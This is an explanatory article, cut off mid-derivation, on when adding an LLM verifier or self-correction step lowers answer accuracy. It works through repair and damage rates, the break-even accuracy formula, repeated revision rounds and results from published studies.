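# When adding an LLM verifier makes final answers worse

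## What does an LLM verifier do, and what mistakes can it make?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. People use LLMs to answer questions, solve mathematics problems and write code, but some of the answers are wrong. A common remedy is to have an LLM read the question and the proposed answer, and judge whether the answer is right, before the answer goes out. The model that produces the first answer is the *generator*, and the model that judges it is the *verifier*, which papers also call a judge, critic or reviewer. The generator and verifier can be different models or the same one. *Self-correction* means that a model checks and revises its own answer without new outside evidence.

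*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model reviews its correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if Terry eats two yogurts a day and four cost 5 dollars. It correctly answered 75 dollars, since 60 yogurts make 15 packs at 5 dollars each. A second prompt told the model to review its answer and find problems with it, and the model reported one. It calculated that a pack lasts two days, so yogurt costs 2.50 dollars a day, but then multiplied that by 15, the number of packs, instead of by 30 days. When a third prompt asked for an improved answer, the model gave 37.50 dollars.

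The same three prompts also led the model to correct its answer to a problem about gift bags for a party. The model had subtracted the guests who would not turn up, then multiplied by 0.75 bags per invited guest, a figure that already allowed for those absences. The review wrongly identified the 0.75 as the error, although the problem itself gives that figure. But the new calculation allowed for the absent guests only once, which changed the answer from $18 to the correct $24.

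People added this step because checking a solution looks easier than finding one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) took that as a premise in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, where they trained one model to score another's solutions. The idea comes from complexity theory, where some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. Colouring a map-like graph so that no two neighbours match can take a long search, but checking a finished colouring takes one pass over the edges. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to chains of reasoning, because a generator has to find a whole consistent sequence of deductions, while a verifier only has to check the sequence it is given. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that the argument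 applies to language models. They argued that a task's complexity matters to an algorithm that solves it, but should be irrelevant to a language model to the extent that the model is doing approximate retrieval. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) makes the same objection. However the models work, some answers can't be checked by inspecting the answer alone, as a colouring can. To confirm "75 dollars", a verifier has to follow the sum or redo it, with the same chances to make a mistake.

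### Three uses of a verdict

A verifier's verdict affects the final answer only if the system has a rule for acting on it. One such rule sends a rejected answer back for revision. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) uses about the simplest version. The verifier sees the problem and the solution but never the reference answer, and either accepts the solution or rejects it with a critique. After a rejection, the generator receives its own solution and the critique and writes one revision, which becomes the final answer whether or not it is better. An accepted solution stays unchanged. Other systems repeat the process until the verifier accepts an answer or a limit is reached.

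Some systems combine the verdict and the revision in one step. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studies several protocols in which the model gets its earlier answer with an instruction to reconsider, and the only sign of a rejection is that the new answer differs. A system may also have a *gate*, a rule for deciding whether to revise each answer or keep the original.

The system can also discard a rejected answer and ask the generator again, without a critique, until the verifier accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this rejection sampling in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They allow up to ten attempts and keep the last one if the verifier accepts none. As the attempt limit rises, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the *acceptance precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

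The remaining use of a verifier is to choose among several candidate answers from the generator, with the system returning the one the verifier ranks highest. Cobbe and colleagues scored 100 candidates per problem and returned the top one. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had verifiers either compare ten candidates in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons per question, or rate each candidate from 1 to 5. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this from verification proper, in which each candidate passes or fails on its own against a standard of correctness. The distinction matters when every candidate is wrong, because a pass-or-fail verifier can reject them all, while a system that picks the top-ranked candidate still returns a wrong answer.

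Choosing and resampling only pick among answers that the generator produces without feedback from the verifier, so they can do harm only by passing over a right answer and returning a wrong one. Revision changes the answer itself, so it can produce a correct solution that no first attempt contained, but it can also introduce a new wrong answer, such as 37.50 dollars.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

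An answer is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, which makes four cases. Here they are with invented counts for 100 answers, 80 of them correct:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 70 (correct acceptances) | 10 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 5 (false acceptances) | 15 (detections) | 20 |

The *starting accuracy*, written $p$, is the share of answers that are correct before the verifier acts, here 80%. Some papers call it the base rate. Three rates describe the verifier:

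- The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
- The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts: 5 of 20, or 25%. It is always one minus the detection rate.

Each of these rates uses a single row of the table, so none depends directly on how many answers were right to begin with. Neither the false rejection rate nor the detection rate means much alone. For example, a verifier that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but a false rejection rate of 100%. *Strictness* means how readily a verifier rejects answers, as distinct from how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

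### What a revision does to an answer

When the system revises answers, the final result also depends on how the generator responds to the verdict. Zhang sorts the results into four groups, by whether the answer was right before revision and whether it was right after. To continue the example, suppose the generator makes five of the ten correct answers sent back to it wrong and fixes three of the fifteen wrong ones.

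| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (80) | 75 | 5 |
| Wrong at first (20) | 3 | 17 |

The *repair rate*, $r$, is the share of initially wrong answers that are correct after the whole check-and-revise step (3 of 20, or 15%). The *damage rate*, $d$, is the share of initially correct answers that are wrong after that step (5 of 80, or 6.25%). Zhang calls these the recovery rate and the harm rate.

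The system starts with 80 correct answers and ends with 78. Its repair rate is more than twice its damage rate, but it had four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. For any repair rate $r$ and damage rate $d$, the verifier lowers accuracy when the starting accuracy is above the *break-even accuracy*, $r/(r+d)$.

A false rejection does damage only if the generator then replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. Tanveer tracks the outcome of each rejection, including cases where the generator reads the critique and returns the same answer. In those cases, the rejection doesn't affect accuracy, whether or not it was justified. Tanveer also counts miscorrections, in which one wrong answer replaces another. If the system revises only the answers the verifier rejects, the damage rate can't exceed the false rejection rate, and the repair rate can't exceed the detection rate.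 How far the rates fall below these limits depends on the generator.

### Why the verifier's own accuracy does not settle the matter

A verifier can be right most of the time and still make final answers worse. The verifier in the tables is right 85 times in 100 (70 correct acceptances and 15 detections), but adding it reduced the number of correct final answers by two.

A more lenient verifier, working on the same 100 answers with the same generator, rejects no correct answers and catches only 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 85%. The generator again fixes one in five of the wrong answers it gets back, which here means one answer, and spoils no correct ones, so the system ends with 81 correct answers.

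Accuracy counts every mistaken verdict as one error, but in a revision system the two kinds of mistake affect the final answer differently. A false acceptance leaves a wrong answer in place, so the user is no worse off than without a verifier, while a false rejection can lead the system to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A verifier that accepts every answer would score 80% here without changing any of them.

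Correcting for the mix of right and wrong answers does not rescue the measure. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. By that measure the strict verifier scores 81.25% and the lenient one 62.5%, so the ranking favours the verifier that made things worse. (With a generator that was better at repairs, the strict verifier could come out ahead. The point is that no score for the verifier alone contains that information.)

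Lu and colleagues similarly argue that verifier accuracy gives an incomplete picture in rejection sampling. They propose measuring acceptance precision minus starting accuracy instead.

### Verdicts and sound checks

Some verifiers are ordinary programs rather than language models. A check is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer. Stechly and colleagues use three sound checks: a loop that compares the colours at the two ends of every edge in a graph, an algebra library that checks whether an arithmetic expression equals 24, and a program that steps through a plan to confirm that each action is legal and that the plan reaches its goal. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof checker is also sound, although it may fail to confirm a valid proof, for instance by running out of time.

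Unit tests run a piece of code and compare its behaviour with what the test's author expected. They try only some inputs, so faulty code can pass, and Stroebl and colleagues therefore class them with LLM judges as imperfect verifiers. Tests can also reject good code, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns about both problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task whose tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions crash on the import. In another task, the tests cover three separate bugs but the description covers only one. OpenAI later found overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro as well, the benchmark it had recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

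Still, a test is a fixed procedure, so people can read it, find the fault and fix it. An LLM verdict doesn't guarantee that an answer is right or wrong, and the reasoning that comes with it may also be wrong, as it was in the review of Terry's yogurts.

### Reading the numbers in other papers

Papers on this subject use the same terms to mean opposite things, so the figures below follow the definitions above, even where the original paper used different terms.

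The main trouble is that papers use the word "positive" in opposite senses. In *Variation in Verification*, and in the work of Lu and colleagues and of Stechly and colleagues, a positive is an answer that the verifier accepts. Stechly and colleagues therefore call a valid solution that the verifier rejects a "false negative". *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) calls the same mistake a "false positive", because it defines a positive as an answer that the verifier flags as an error.

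| Event | If "positive" means accepted | If "positive" means flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer rejected (false rejection) | false negative | false positive |
| Wrong answer rejected (detection) | true negative | true positive |
| Wrong answer accepted (false acceptance) | false positive | false negative |

The meaning of "recall" also changes with the convention. Samanta and colleagues use it for the detection rate, as does Tanveer. Under the other convention, it is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

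Even "false rejection rate" has more than one meaning. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) uses it for the share of rejected answers that are correct. In the running example, that share is 10 of 25, or 40%, while the false rejection rate as defined above is 12.5%.

Revision rates are also confusing because papers use different denominators. The three repairs in the example are 3% of all answers, 15% of the initially wrong answers and 12% of the rejections. Huang and colleagues chart changes as shares of all answers. Samanta and colleagues report the damage rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the system "broke", and the repair rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that it "fixed". Tanveer's "repair rate" is a share of rejections. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026)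 gives transitions as percentages of all cases, and also gives repair as a percentage of the wrong cases and damage as a percentage of the right ones.

When a paper reports shares of all answers, the damage rate is the right-to-wrong share divided by $p$, and the repair rate is the wrong-to-right share divided by $1-p$. If the paper omits the starting accuracy, $p$ is the sum of the right-to-right and right-to-wrong shares.

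A program cannot read some verdicts because the model ran out of space or did not follow the required format, and no such conversion exists for these. Tanveer counts an unreadable review as an acceptance, which lowers both the detection rate and the false rejection rate. *Variation in Verification* counts it as half an acceptance and half a rejection.

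## When does checking and revising lower accuracy?

The effect of a check-and-revise step follows from the starting accuracy $p$, the repair rate $r$ and the damage rate $d$. Wrong answers make up a share $1-p$ of the total, so repairs add $(1-p)r$ to the accuracy, while damage to the right ones subtracts $pd$. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

Answers that stay right or stay wrong don't change accuracy. The formula holds exactly for any set of answers scored both before and after the step, regardless of how models behave. Assumptions are needed only when using $r$ and $d$ measured on one set of questions to predict the result on another.

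The change is zero when $(1-p)r = pd$. Solving for $p$ gives the break-even accuracy, $p^* = r/(r+d)$, and substituting that back gives a more convenient form:

$$\Delta = (r+d)(p^* - p).$$

For fixed rates, then, the change falls in a straight line as the starting accuracy rises, and it crosses zero at $p^*$.

Suppose checking and revising fixes 30% of wrong answers ($r$) and spoils 5% of right ones ($d$). The step is six times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, but it still lowers accuracy when the initial accuracy is above the break-even point of 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

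| Starting accuracy | Repaired, per 100 answers | Spoiled, per 100 answers | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| 80% | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 85.7% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.75 | −3.25 |

The same checking and revising step raises accuracy by 9 points for a generator that starts at 60% accuracy but lowers it by 3.25 points for one that starts at 95%. At 95%, the step can correct only 5 answers in every 100 and could make any of the other 95 wrong.

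*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states the same condition in terms of the repair rate, which must exceed $d$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. That multiplier is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a step that spoils more than one in 19 right answers (5.3%) therefore lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong answer.

Zhang published counts for several models that revised their own answers, which let us compute a break-even accuracy for each model. The tasks are GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

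| Model and task | $p$ | $r$ | $d$ | Break-even | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91.5% | −0.3 |

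The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one spoiled right answers more than three times as often, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one's fell, because the smaller model had few right answers to lose. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is almost exactly at its break-even point, with 27 answers repaired and 31 spoiled out of 1,319. About half of its reasoning traces ran into a length limit, so these rates may not hold when it can finish reasoning. Across the settings Zhang tried, always revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference.

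Whether revision lowers accuracy depends not only on starting accuracy but also on how often the model fixes wrong answers and spoils correct ones, since these rates set the break-even point. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100% on logic puzzles without spoiling any correct answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 35% to 34.5% on a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

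A second pass can change the measured accuracy without changing the reasoning, because a scoring program marks an answer wrong if it cannot find one in the expected format. A pass that only fixes the format therefore counts as a repair, and one that garbles it counts as damage. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these format changes from changes in content and finds that format accounts for most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters. This could partly explain Llama-3.1-8B's large gain from a very low start, but Zhang checked individual records for only two models, neither of them Llama-3.1-8B.

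### What a rejection means when most answers are right

The same imbalance affects how likely a rejected answer is to be wrong. Suppose a verifier rejects 85% of wrong answers and 35% of correct ones, and it checks 2,000 answers from a generator that is 95% accurate. It rejects 85 of the 100 wrong answers and 665 of the 1,900 correct ones, so only about 11% of the 750 rejected answers are actually wrong.

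Now give the same verifier 2,000 answers from a generator that is right 60% of the time. It rejects 680 of the 800 wrong answers and 420 of the 1,200 correct ones, so 62% of its rejections are justified. The verifier hasn't changed. In general, with detection rate $D$ and false rejection rate $F$, the share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{(1-p)D}{(1-p)D + pF}.$$

Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that even a fairly good test raises more false alarms than true ones. If 95% of the initial answers are correct, this verifier would need to cut its false rejection rate from 35% to about 4.5% for even half of its rejections to be correct.

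Suppose the generator that starts at 95% accuracy corrects half of the 85 wrong answers sent back to it, about 42. Its final accuracy will fall if it also changes more than 42 of the 665 correct answers sent back to wrong ones. To avoid that, it must keep the right answer in about 94% of the cases where the verifier wrongly rejects it.

### Counting answers before and after

Accuracy figures from before and after a step don't show how many answers the step corrected and how many it spoiled. Reitich proposes a *paired audit*, which scores the same questions by the same rule before and after the step and publishes the counts for all four outcomes. Reitich calls $r$ the correction rate and $d$ the corruption rate.

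The main demonstration uses two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, and 500 program-generated arithmetic problems, with 100 at each of five nesting depths. Each model solved the problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt. The models weren't asked for a verdict or a critique, so this isn't strictly verification, but the effect on accuracy is calculated the same way.

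| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 83.8% | 67.4% |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) | 34.6% | 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoiled of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 16.4 points because it started far above its break-even accuracy of about 59%. Above that level, revision spoils more answers than it corrects. Mistral started far below its break-even accuracy of about 93%.

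The loss in the first row required both a high starting accuracy and poor rates. According to the formula, the first row's rates would have raised accuracy by about 16 points for a model that started at 34.6%, and the second row's rates would have raised it by about 8 points for a model that started at 83.8%. The first row's rates are poor because the solutions came from a model that was wrong about two times in three when it worked alone.

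Reitich's second experiment varied the material in the reviser's prompt. Llama 3.2 wrote one program for each of 960 tasks derived from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Reitich then asked the model to revise the 357 programs that had passed their unit tests. It broke 28 of them (7.8%) without helper material and 100 (28.0%) when the prompt also contained helper material that Mistral had generated for the task. The model, instruction, starting programs and tests were the same both times. Eighty-three programs failed only with the helper material, and 11 failed only without it.

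Every program in this test passed at the start, so the test measures only damage, meaning how often revision breaks a working program, and not repairs. The results therefore don't show whether the helper material was harmful overall. The other 603 programs had failed, and to break even, the revision step would have needed to repair about 17% of them with the helper material, against about 5% without it. Useful helper material might achieve that. But the experiment does show that the damage rate depends on the contents of the prompt, and that a small change to the prompt can more than triple it.

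The rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich estimated $r$ and $d$ on two batches of generated arithmetic problems and used them to predict the accuracy on a third batch when Mistral sees Llama 3.2's solutions. One method used a single pair of rates for all depths of nesting, and the other used a separate pair for each depth. When the third batch had the same mix of depths, both methods were off by about 0.8 points on average. When Reitich reweighted that batch to a single depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points for the pooled rates and 3.75 points for the separate ones. The pooled rates were too high for some depths and too low for others, and these errors had cancelled when the mix was even.

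Someone who measures the rates on a benchmark and then deploys the system on harder questions faces the same danger, usually without a label for difficulty. Reitich looked for a substitute for that label on GSM8K. In that set-up one model chose between two candidate answers, and the same accounting applies. Of six simple features of the problem text, the number of sentences separated the results best. Accuracy rose on problems of one to five sentences and fell from 53.7% to 51.5% on longer ones. The longer problems had the lowest starting accuracy, but accuracy still fell because the repair rate was only about 4%. This evidence is thin, since the fall amounts to three problems out of 134 and Reitich picked the feature after looking at all six.

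### What two totals can and cannot reveal

Many published results give only the accuracy before and after revision. In the best-known case, from 2023, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 200 GSM8K problems and then review its own answers. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two.

Reitich worked out from the first two totals that GPT-4 must have spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so it repaired between zero and nine and spoiled between eight and 17. The damage rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

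The published totals fit both ends of that range, which call for different remedies. If GPT-4 repaired nothing and spoiled eight answers, the review step was useless and dropping it makes sense. If it repaired all nine wrong answers and spoiled 17 right ones, the review was excellent at fixing errors, and protecting the right answers would have raised the score to 200 out of 200.

Knowing how the procedure works can narrow the range. In a second run, Huang and colleagues used the reference answers to stop revision as soon as an answer was right. GPT-4 then got 195 answers right. Right answers were never revised, so none could be spoiled, and GPT-4 must have repaired exactly four of its nine errors. That run allowed up to two rounds, so its repair rate doesn't carry over to the single round above. If the single round had also repaired four errors, GPT-4 would have spoiled 12 of its 191 right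 answers, when it could have spoiled only four without lowering accuracy.

A large drop in accuracy implies a high damage rate, the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. It must have spoiled at least about half of its right answers, and more if it also corrected any wrong ones. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K, which means a damage rate of at least about 30%. Neither model started near 100%, so even a model with mediocre starting accuracy can get worse if its damage rate is high enough.

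### Repeated rounds

Some systems check and revise several times. If $r$ and $d$ are the same in every round, the accuracy after the next round is made up of the right answers that survive and the wrong ones that the step repairs:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-d)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t).$$

The accuracy stops changing when $p_{t+1} = p_t$, and solving for that value gives $r/(r+d)$, the break-even accuracy again. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides gives

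$$p_{t+1} - p^* = (1-r-d)\,(p_t - p^*).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the current accuracy and the break-even accuracy by $1-r-d$. With $r$ at 30% and $d$ at 5% that factor is 0.65, and two generators with very different starts drift towards the same 85.7%:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong generator | 95.0% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 88.3% | 86.8% | 85.7% |
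| Weak generator | 60.0% | 69.0% | 74.9% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 85.7% |

The strong generator loses the most accuracy in the first round and a little more in each later round. Even when accuracy has leveled off, each round still corrects about 4.3% of all answers and makes another 4.3% wrong, so which questions the system gets right depends on when it stops.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They call $1-d$ the "confidence level" and $r$ the "critique score". They tested the model on eight LLMs, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instructions and general knowledge. In each case they estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round, then compared the curve the formula predicts with the results of five actual rounds, in which they asked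 the question again along with the previous answer. The predicted and actual curves were close.

Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B mixtures of right and wrong first answers, with starting accuracies of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. After repeated rounds, all six runs converged on the same accuracy. In another test, they stopped revising each answer once it was right, which made the damage rate zero. Accuracy then climbed towards 100%, as the formula predicts.

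Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which is misleading because it is one only for a model that starts below it. When a model starts above the limit, as in their own run from 100%, its accuracy falls to that level.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrived at the same rule by treating each answer as a two-state Markov chain, in which an answer is either correct or incorrect and its chance of switching depends only on its current state. They advise continuing only while $r/d$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$. They tested seven models on GSM8K, on the harder MATH problems, and on StrategyQA, whose questions need several implicit steps. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

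Liu and Meng describe a sharp boundary in these results at a damage rate of 0.5%, which separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't. This boundary can't be general, because the break-even formula allows a much higher damage rate when the starting accuracy is lower or the repair rate is higher. In Zhang's counts, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points with a damage rate of 4.2%. A limit as low as 0.5% makes sense for models that already answer nearly everything correctly. At a starting accuracy of 95%, a step with a 0.5% damage rate must repair 9.5% of the errors to break even.

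Liu and Meng also tried to lower the damage rate directly, with a prompt that makes the LLM verify its answer before refining it. For GPT-4o-mini, the damage rate dropped from 2% to zero, and refinement raised accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-4}$ in a paired test). A 2% damage rate can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in a single round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to LLMs whose damage rate was already below 0.5%, as the model predicts.

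Once the prompt stopped the damage, the change in accuracy was $(1-p)r$, so a gain of only 0.2 points means that GPT-4o-mini repaired very few answers. Liu and Meng suspect that raising the repair rate requires training.

### When the rates do not stay constant

The repeated-round model assumes that the two rates stay constant, which might not be true for several reasons. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama3-8B and found that both rates were nearly constant from round to round. Their set-up made this result more likely, because Llama3-8B saw only its latest answer.

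Some wrong answers are easier to repair than others. Suppose a generator has 100 wrong answers, of which 50 have a 60% chance of repair in each round and 50 have no chance. The first round repairs 30 of the 100, or 30%. That leaves 20 repairable answers among 70, so the second round repairs 12, or 17%. The third repairs about five of the remaining 58, or 8%. The repair rate falls because fewer of the remaining answers are repairable, even though no question has become harder. A forecast that assumed the first round's rate would continue would greatly overestimate later repairs.

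Something similar happens with code. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing their own failed programs over up to ten attempts. A failed program was 36 times as likely to be fixed if another first attempt at the same task had passed than if every first attempt had failed. In 38% to 49% of the cases that were never fixed, the model repeated the same wrong program for all ten attempts. The first repair attempt also brought 53% of the total gain, but that alone isn't evidence against constant rates, which would also produce the largest gain in the first round.

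The rates can also change with the strength of the generator, so $p$ and $r$ can vary together. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a model with a starting accuracy of 66% on GSM8K repaired 26.8% of its errors, while one with 94% repaired only 16.7%. A plausible reason is that the errors a strong model still makes are the hard ones. This lower repair rate makes revision riskier for strong generators than the worked example suggests. At 94% accuracy and a 16.7% repair rate, revision lowers accuracy if the damage rate exceeds about 1.1%. With the weaker model's repair rate, that threshold would be about 1.7%.

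The rates can also shift the other way, so that the predicted loss doesn't occur. Suppose a revision is just a second attempt, with the same chance of being right as the first, whatever the first answer was. It will correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, but on average the two cancel. The break-even accuracy then equals the model's original accuracy.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models four-option mathematics questions and let each reconsider its answers. For four of the models, revising was statistically indistinguishable from answering afresh, and the fifth did slightly worse when revising. The first answers were between 75.0% and 94.8% correct, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points. If all five had corrected 30% of their wrong answers (the repair rate) and changed 5% of their right answers to wrong ones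 (the damage rate), the weakest would have gained 3.75 points and the strongest would have lost 3.2. It is therefore risky to use a break-even point calculated from one model's rates to decide whether another model should revise.

The model also assumes that two answers with the same status are equally likely to end up correct, regardless of how they were reached. Reitich tested this with a two-step chain. Mistral revised its answer after seeing Llama 3.2's solution, then Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced it if it judged the answer wrong. Multiplying the rates of the two steps predicted the final accuracy reasonably well on average, but using one set of rates for all problems gave errors of 10.7 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic and 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut those errors to 6.2 and 1.7 points.

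Finally, the formula assumes that the system reconsiders every answer in every round. If the system instead stops once the verifier accepts an answer, later rounds can neither damage nor repair that answer. The verifier's behaviour may also change, for instance if it rejects more correct answers in later rounds. A reversal in the direction of accuracy is one sign that the formula may not fit, because constant rates can't produce a reversal unless $r+d$ exceeds 1. Yet Huang and colleagues saw GPT-4-Turbo go from 91.5% to 88.0% and back up to 90.0% on GSM8K, even though it mostly kept its first answers. On 200 questions, that is a net loss of seven correct answers followed by a net gain of four, which could easily be chance. A forecast fitted to the first round alone would have treated the initial loss as the start of a trend.

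## What happens to an answer after the verifier rejects it?

When the verifier rejects an answer, accuracy changes only if the generator then replaces a correct answer with a wrong one or a wrong answer with a correct one.

Let $D$ be the detection rate and $F$ the false rejection rate, as before. Let $f$ be the share of rejected wrong answers that the generator fixes, and $b$ the share of rejected correct answers that it breaks. If the system revises only what the verifier rejects, then $r = Df$ and $d = Fb$, and the change in accuracy is

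$$\Delta = (1-p)\,D f - p\,F b.$$

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for chemistry answers that a program checks against databases. Of the molecular formulas four LLMs gave, 22% were wrong. The program caught 82% of the errors, and the LLMs fixed 97% of those. At these rates, 4.5% of the formulas would still be wrong afterwards if no correct formula was changed to a wrong one. The actual figure was 4%.

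A generator *obeys* a rejection if it changes its answer and *ignores* it if it returns the same one. When a question has only one right answer, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, so $b$ is the share of false rejections that the generator obeys. Obeying a justified rejection may not correct the answer, because the new one may also be wrong.

### Three reviewers, the same 100 solutions

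Tanveer recorded what happened after every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models reviewed the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's mid-sized open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can solve almost none of the problems. Gemini wrote all the revisions.

| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
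|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – replaced by another wrong answer (miscorrected) | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – left unchanged (critique ignored) | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – left unchanged (critique ignored) | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors but led to fewer repairs than gpt-oss-20b. It caught 85% of the wrong answers and Gemini fixed 22% of those, for a repair rate of 19% of all wrong answers. With gpt-oss-20b as the verifier, 56% were caught and Gemini fixed 44% of those, for a repair rate of 25%. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0005$), but the 6-point gain from self-review could be ($p = 0.146$), and so could the difference between the two final scores ($p = 0.238$).

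Self-review also rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. Gemini changed three of them, which made all three wrong because each problem has only one correct numerical answer. In one case, the reviewer objected that 17 sets of three points need not give 17 different circles, and mentioned the nine-point circle, a standard object in triangle geometry. Gemini then changed its correct answer of 17 to 7. Another review used an unexplained formula for placing bishops on a chessboard, which gives 42, but the reference answer is 38.

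Self-review repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers and damaged 3 of 52 correct ones. At those rates, it lowers accuracy for any generator that starts above about 76%. Gemini started well below that, but a generator that started at 90% would lose about 3 points.

The damage would have been much worse if Gemini had changed its answer after all 18 false rejections. It would have ended with 52 + 9 − 18 = 43 correct answers, nine fewer than with no review. Tanveer attributes the low damage rate to "revision inertia" in the generator and warns that a low damage rate can hide a poor reviewer.

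Gemini changed 78% of the wrong answers that self-review rejected (32 of 41) but only 17% of the right ones (3 of 18), so "inertia" doesn't quite describe its behavior. A plausible reason is that a model tends to reach the same answer again when it reworks a problem it can solve, while its answers to a problem it can't solve vary between attempts. Tao and colleagues saw a similar pattern without a verifier. On four-option mathematics questions, models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones.

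This selectivity matters more than how obedient the generator is overall. Suppose it obeys the same share $o$ of all rejections, justified or not, and a share $s$ of its changes to wrong answers produce the right one. Then $r = Dos$ and $d = Fo$, and the break-even accuracy is

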